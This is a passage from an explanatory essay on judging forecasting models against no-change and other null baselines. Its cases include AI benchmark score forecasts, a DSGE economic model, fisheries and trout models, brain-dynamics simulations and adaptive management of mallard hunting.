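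One test uses the scores of 28 models on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with known release dates. The problems were released between May 2023 and April 2025. The no-change forecast predicts that a model will solve the same share of next month's problems as it did of this month's. The historical mean forecast is the average of all earlier months, weighted equally. The table gives the mean absolute errors of forecasts one month ahead, on a scale from zero to one, for LiveCodeBench and for a broader test with 19 open models on ten other sets of tasks.

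| Forecast | LiveCodeBench | Ten other sets |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.085 | 0.0174 |
| Linear trend | 0.085 | 0.0153 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.088 | 0.0134 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.091 | 0.0137 |
| Historical mean | 0.155 | 0.0216 |

On LiveCodeBench, the no-change forecast had the lowest error of all the methods, 45% below that of the historical mean. Its lead over the linear trend was only 0.0003, too small to matter, but its advantage over the historical mean is more convincing. Models may have seen some of the older problems during training, which would raise their early scores, but the advantage over the historical mean was still 39% when Thomas and colleagues used only problems released after each model's training data ended.

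An error of 0.085 is still 8.5 percentage points, though much of it may come from the small number of problems, about 44 in an average month. If a model can solve half of all such problems, chance alone would make its scores in two months differ by eight or nine points on average. Averaging recent months should reduce that noise, but exponential smoothing did slightly worse, perhaps because the underlying scores were changing quickly.

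On the ten other sets, every time-series method beat the no-change forecast, and Chronos-2 had 23% less error than it. When Thomas and colleagues forecast yearly scores instead, the improvement shrank to 3%. Yearly scores average over more questions, so they contain less noise for smoothing to remove.

In the monthly test, the no-change forecast had a smaller error than the historical mean but was worse at picking the model that would score highest the next month. When a month's questions are unusually hard, all the models' scores fall together, and a forecast that allows for this has a smaller error without ranking the models any better. After Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all models shared, the no-change forecast's advantage over the historical mean fell from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23%.

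## What a pass or a failure justifies

If a model loses to the no-change forecast, we know directly only that its errors were larger on those held-out points. Someone who concludes that the equations are wrong and the model is useless also assumes that the loss was not bad luck, that nothing but the equations caused it, and that the intended use depends on the part that failed. Someone who trusts a model that has won assumes that it will keep winning under the conditions and at the horizons where people will use it. If they will use it to choose an action, it also has to predict what that action will do. Significance tests address luck, but the other assumptions need separate evidence.

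### Finding the cause of a failure

*A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* (Koons, Riecke and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why a population model may fail to beat a simple null model. The model's mechanism may not matter, its parameters may be wrong, the sample may be too small to detect the mechanism's effect, or another variable may be hiding that effect. The comparison can't show which reason applies, but follow-up checks often can.

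| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bad starting state | Keep the parameters and restart the model from the last observation or a filtered estimate | The model now beats no change |
| Poorly determined parameters | Simulate data from the fitted model, refit it to them and forecast | The refitted model loses, although the exact parameters would have won |
| Noisy data | Repeat the counts, average the repeats, then refit and forecast again | The model gains on no change as the counts improve |
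| Changed system | Plot the difference in error by forecast origin, and refit to recent data only | The model won up to some date and lost afterwards |
| Little to predict at that horizon | Forecast simulated data with the exact parameters, and try other methods on the real data | Even the exact parameters barely win, and neither does any other method |
| Wrong equations | Compare the real loss with the losses in simulated data, and try other equations on the real data | The real loss is larger than the simulations produce, or other equations win |

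The starting state is the easiest to check, because the modeller doesn't have to refit anything. The simulations take more work but can separate several causes at once. Take the earlier series, which drifts up by 1 per step with a typical random step of 3. If the drift is estimated from only four past changes, even the right equation loses to the no-change forecast one step ahead, with a mean squared error of 11.25 against 10. A modeller who loses by about this much may just have too few data. If the drift were only 0.1, knowing it exactly would reduce the error from 9.01 to 9, so there would be almost nothing to predict. But if the model's observed error were 20 over many held-out points, neither scarce data nor a small drift would be enough to explain it, and the modeller should suspect the equation or a change in the system.

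These simulations can mislead if the equations leave out something important, because the fitting may treat its effects as random noise. The simulated data will then be too noisy, and the real series will look impossible to forecast. The modeller should therefore also try other methods on the real data. If exponential smoothing or a search for similar past states beats the no-change forecast, the model missed something predictable in the series.

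A failure can also have several causes. A short, noisy record makes both the parameters uncertain and the starting state inaccurate, so fixing only one of these may reduce the model's error without bringing it down to that of the no-change forecast.

### An economy with little left to forecast

Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, argue that good policy can leave even a correct model with almost nothing to forecast. They tested a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model of the United States, in which households, firms and a central bank respond to one another and to random shocks. For each forecast made from 1992 to 2004, they re-estimated the model's 36 parameters using only data available at the time.

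Beyond the current quarter, the model's forecasts explained almost none of the variation in inflation and less than 10% of the variation in economic growth. Forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff and by a statistical model were about as poor. The DSGE model did usually beat the no-change forecast, but it did no better than a constant equal to the average over the test period. (Nobody could have known that average in advance.)

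Edge and Gürkaynak explain this through the central bank's behaviour. If the bank expects high inflation, it raises interest rates to prevent it. If it succeeds, inflation departs from the target only because of shocks that nobody foresaw. Suppose that 80% of any departure would normally last into the next quarter, but the bank offsets nine-tenths of that, so only 8% lasts. The formulas for series that return to an average then give the skill of a forecaster who knows all this:

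| | Skill over the long-run mean | Skill over no change |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bank's response | 64% | 10% |
| With the bank's response | 0.6% | 46% |

Stabilising inflation makes its long-run mean a very hard forecast to beat, but makes the no-change forecast easier to beat, because that forecast treats every departure from the mean as lasting. Edge and Gürkaynak's results match this pattern.

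In a calm period, a crude model that treats inflation as a constant plus random noise would make nearly the same forecasts as the correct model. Edge and Gürkaynak therefore conclude that forecasts from such a period can't show which model is right, and that a model with no forecasting ability may still correctly describe what would happen under a different policy. Engel and West's explanation of exchange rates also implies that even a correct model could predict little of their movement.

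Two economists objected in comments printed with the paper. Ricardo Reis pointed to 2008–10, when inflation and growth fell sharply and the model made large, persistent errors. He argued that if effective policy had been the reason for the weak forecasts, those errors would have been very unlikely unless policy had suddenly stopped working. He thought that larger shocks had exposed the model's faults. Christopher Sims objected to calling the forecasts poor, since the model had significantly beaten the no-change forecast and the statistical model, and the constant model relied on future data. He added that interest rates had moved predictably in those years. If the model's estimate of their effect on the economy had been wrong, it would have wrongly forecast swings in growth and inflation. It did not, which is some evidence for the model, although the crude constant model would not have forecast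 any swings either.

Edge and Gürkaynak suggest checking their explanation by simulating data from the model under different policy rules and seeing how well the simulated data can be forecast, but they left this for later research. They also concede that their model does not strictly imply unpredictable inflation, because its central bank has to trade off stable prices against stable wages and output. Their explanation is plausible, but without the check, anyone whose model forecasts badly could offer the same one.

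### What a pass supports

Suppose a population of 20 animals grows logistically at a rate of 0.3 a year. A model with a carrying capacity of 1,000 forecasts 26.8 animals after one year, and a model with a carrying capacity of 10,000 forecasts 27.0. If the next count is 27, both models easily beat the no-change forecast of 20. But their forecasts for year 20 are about 890 and 4,470. Passing the one-year test is therefore good evidence for the growth rate but almost no evidence for forecasts 20 years ahead.

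Conditions can also change. The DSGE model had no financial sector and nothing to stop interest rates from falling far below zero. Neither omission mattered much before 2007. During the financial crisis, both the model and a panel of professional forecasters failed to predict the recession a year ahead. The professionals' forecasts generally improved as each quarter approached, but the model's did not, and it predicted deeply negative interest rates. Its forecasts had been competitive for years, but in a calm economy, which did not test how it would do in a crisis.

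### Inputs that leave no trace in the data

A model can also correctly predict how a system behaves when left alone but mispredict how it responds to an intervention. This is one reason to take the fitted ciliate models' disagreement about culling seriously. In September 2026, García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues examined the problem in a simulation in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*. Researchers train large models on brain recordings from many people and adapt them to new individuals. They usually test how well these models reconstruct or predict recordings, but a doctor choosing a form of brain stimulation would need to know how the patient's brain will respond to it.

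The simulated systems follow the equation

$$dx=(cx+d-ax^3+bu)\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

Here *x* is the state, *u* is an input such as stimulation, and the gain *b* sets how strongly the system responds to that input. The constants *a*, *c* and *d* determine two resting points, and the last term adds random shocks. Without input, *bu* is zero for any *b*, so recordings of the undisturbed system contain no information about *b*.

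Undisturbed data, however much is collected, can't distinguish systems that differ only in gain, even though the same input can affect them differently. The gains in the study ranged from 0.6 to 1.45. If *a* and *c* are one and *d* is zero, a lasting push must exceed about 0.385 to move the state from one resting point to the other, ignoring the random shocks. An input of 0.4 produces a push of 0.58 at the highest gain, which is enough to move the state, but only 0.24 at the lowest.

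García Alanis and colleagues trained two identical neural networks on 60 simulated systems, one using only undisturbed runs and the other using runs with random input pulses. They then adapted each network to 20 new systems by adjusting only three numbers, using between 2 and 100 exact values of the system's rate of change. About half of those values came from periods with an input.

In one of the new systems, the network trained on undisturbed runs predicted nearly the same rates of change whether the input was on or off. It correctly predicted that a strong pulse would move the state to the other resting point, but it also predicted a substantial chance of that move for pulses too weak to cause it. The network would have passed a test that used only the strong pulse.

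This network was also worse at predicting undisturbed runs, so the two networks differ in more than their response to inputs. But additional training runs suggest that training with inputs mattered more than training on a wider range of states. With two values from each new system, the error in the predicted rates of change was 3.12 for a network trained on the wider range of states without inputs, and 1.61 for one trained with inputs but only on the usual states.

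García Alanis and colleagues also fitted the correct form of equation directly to each new system. With two or three values, this fit did not recover the two resting points in any of the 20 systems, but with eight it was competitive with the better network. Because the form of the equation was correct, the failures with two or three values came entirely from a lack of data. Real brain recordings would be much harder for all these methods, because the simulation had no measurement error and supplied exact rates of change.

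### The forecast trap

Even among models that include the intervention, the best forecaster may not lead to the best decisions. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) demonstrates this with simulated fisheries. In one of them, a manager sets fixed levels of fishing for striped bass and herring and also wants to protect cormorants, which eat herring. The manager can count the bass and cormorants but not the herring. One model forecast both counts accurately, but the policy that was best according to that model achieved only 38% of the possible benefit. A model with much worse forecasts led to a nearly optimal policy.

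Boettiger's other example, a single fish stock with a new catch limit every year, makes the reason clearer. If future catches are not discounted, the best long-run policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the growth. A model therefore needs to get that size right, even if it gets the amount of growth wrong. The model that forecast more accurately in Boettiger's example put that size too low, so the manager overfished.

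A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the true stock grows logistically with a growth rate of 0.4 and a carrying capacity of 1 million tonnes. One manager's model has the right carrying capacity but a growth rate of only 0.2. Another's has a growth rate of 0.56 and a carrying capacity of 600,000 tonnes. Each manager counts the stock every year and lets boats catch everything above the stock size at which the model predicts the fastest growth.

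| Thousand tonnes | Growth rate too low | Carrying capacity too low |
|---|---|---|
| Stock left after fishing | 500 | 300 |
| Predicted growth by next year | 50 | 84 |
| Actual growth, and so the catch | 100 | 84 |

The model with the wrong carrying capacity forecasts perfectly, yet its manager catches less and leaves fewer fish in the sea. The manager has no reason to doubt the model, because every new count confirms it. (Boettiger's example is less extreme, and there the better forecaster was also more accurate for an unfished stock.)

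Comparison with the no-change forecast makes the wrong model look better here too. Each manager keeps the stock steady, so the count before fishing is the same every year and the no-change forecast is exact. The manager with the better policy counts 600 each year, but that manager's model forecasts 550, so it does worse than no change. The other manager's count and model forecast are both 384, so that model ties with no change. As with inflation, successful control makes the series uninformative about the model.

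More data of the same kind don't help. Boettiger simulated a manager who began 99% confident in the model that led to good decisions and updated that confidence after each observation. The manager soon switched to the model that forecast better, and catches and the stock ended up lower than if the manager had ignored the new data. Adding 40 other models improved the results only slightly.

A manager can escape the trap by trying something that no model recommends. In the simplified example, closing the fishery for one year would leave 384 thousand tonnes in the sea. The model with the low carrying capacity predicts that growth would then fall from 84 to 77, but it would rise to 95. The experiment means giving up a year's catch, and in a real fishery, random variation could hide the difference. Boettiger also recommends considering a broader set of models and choosing policies that work acceptably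 under many of them. The simulations show that better forecasts do not guarantee better decisions, but they don't show how common the trap is.

### Predictions for new conditions

*Empirical ecology to support mechanistic modelling* (Railsback, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) argues that ecologists need mechanistic models because managers now have to make decisions about conditions nobody has observed. If a power company wants to divert half of a river's water, past trout counts at normal flows are little help in predicting what will happen. There is no particular reason to trust the no-change forecast either, because it assumes that halving the river's flow makes no difference to the trout.

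Railsback and colleagues prefer models that simulate individual animals. InSTREAM, for example, simulates how each trout chooses where and when to feed, how much energy it gains and how likely a predator is to eat it. Its developers drew on about 150 published studies. Railsback and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of such a model depends less on how many parameters it has than on how well ecologists understand the mechanisms. Being able to use that knowledge is an advantage over the ciliate models, whose parameters all had to come from one short series of counts.

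Craig and Link (2023), in *It is past time to use ecosystem models tactically*, make a similar case for fisheries. Tactical use means informing short-term decisions, such as next year's catch limit. Their main example is Atlantic menhaden, a small fish that supports a large fishery and feeds striped bass. Managers wanted to know how much menhaden the fishery could take while leaving enough for the bass. A model of menhaden alone can't be used to estimate this, so scientists used a simplified food-web model to set a limit on menhaden fishing. They then used a single-species model to turn the limit into catch advice, which the responsible commission adopted for 2021 and 2022.

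Craig and Link reject the objection that food-web models are too uncertain for such decisions, arguing that simpler models have errors too. Where boats catch many species together, advice based on one species at a time has been too optimistic because it ignores how the species affect one another. They add that scientists increasingly fit food-web models to historical data and check them with diagnostics.

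These are good reasons for wanting a mechanistic model, but new conditions are not evidence that a particular model is right. A model with a wrong feeding rule will also produce a forecast for a half-empty river. Managers adopted the menhaden advice, which shows that they found the model useful, not that its predictions were accurate. Craig and Link report that the menhaden scientists compared five models and that the chosen one gave results qualitatively similar to the others'. That is somewhat reassuring, but the models used the same data and could share mistakes.

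A model that loses to the no-change forecast on ordinary forecasts can still be right about the effect of an intervention. That effect is the difference between two outcomes, so an error that shifts both forecasts equally cancels out. Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 trout without a diversion and 800 with one. An unexpected flood then kills 300 trout in either case, leaving 700 without the diversion or 500 with it. If the last count was 750, the no-change forecast for the undiverted river misses by 50 and the model's by 300. Yet the model correctly predicted that the diversion would reduce the count by 200. The modeller has to test whether errors cancel like this.

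### Testing predicted effects

The most direct test is to intervene in some places, leave similar places alone, and compare the difference in outcomes with a prediction made beforehand. The natural baseline is a prediction of no effect, like the "no interaction" prediction for pairs of drugs. Suppose two streams each have 750 trout. A company diverts water from one, and a year later that stream has 560 trout and the other has 700. The estimated effect is a loss of 140 trout. A model that predicted a loss of 200 is off by 60, while "no effect" is off by 140, so the model's skill is 1 − 60/140, or about 0.57. One pair of streams could differ by chance, so a convincing test needs several pairs.

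Railsback and colleagues report that field studies supported InSTREAM's predictions of how diverting water would affect the growth of individual trout and how a habitat restoration project would affect a population. They also report that the model wrongly predicted that trout in a muddy stream would die out because they could not see their food. The population's survival led to the discovery that trout in muddy water feed in a different way, which the model had left out. Several of the paper's authors helped develop or test InSTREAM, and they don't compare its predictions with a simple baseline. Still, these tests are closer to what a river manager needs than a forecast of next year's count in an undisturbed stream would be.

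Where experiments are impossible, researchers can use past events. Reis suggests comparing an economic model's predicted effects of policy with statistical estimates from actual policy changes or natural experiments, and testing each of the model's mechanisms separately. The tuna hindcast is a partial test of this kind, because the model had to predict how abundance would respond to the actual catches. But the same factors may change both fishing and the stock, so the hindcast is weaker evidence than an experiment.

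### Null models in adaptive management

Some managers build testing into their decisions. In adaptive management, they act on the predictions of several competing models, monitor the result, and give more weight to the models that predicted it best. Wildlife agencies have set hunting rules for mallard ducks in central North America this way since 1995. Their four models combine two assumptions about hunting with two about breeding. Hunting deaths either add to natural deaths or partly replace them, and crowding reduces breeding either strongly or weakly.

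Each model began with a weight of 25%, and by 2019 the model with additive hunting deaths and weak crowding had 72%. That rise alone isn't strong evidence for the model, because the weights always add up to 100% and one model can gain weight even if all of them forecast badly. Suppose models A and B start with equal weights, and the observed count has a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B. A's weight then rises to 67%. If a no-change forecast with a realistic spread were added at the same starting weight and gave the count a probability of 0.2, it would end up with 87% and A with only 9%.

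Koons and colleagues compared the mallard models' forecasts for 1996 to 2019 with the no-change forecast. The top-weighted model had the same typical error as no change, but its average bias was more than six times as large. The weighted average of all four models was about eight times as biased as no change. Both the top-weighted model and the weighted average tended to predict too few ducks. A simple statistical model that adjusted the last count for the number of wetlands was less biased than no change.

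The favoured model only tied with the no-change forecast, which repeats last year's count. This does not prove that the model is wrong about hunting, but it makes the model's high weight much less impressive. Koons and colleagues also suspect that the apparent support for additive hunting deaths is partly an artefact. Hunting rates rise and fall with the number of ducks, and the models don't allow crowding to affect natural survival, so an effect of crowding may appear as an effect of hunting.

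The no-change forecast can't replace the models because it doesn't include hunting, so it can't help anyone choose a hunting limit. Koons and colleagues recommend that when the management models can't beat a null model, the agencies develop new models instead of continuing to shift weight among the old ones. For mallards, they suggest using the data on survival and breeding success that the agencies collect every year but had not used to update the models.
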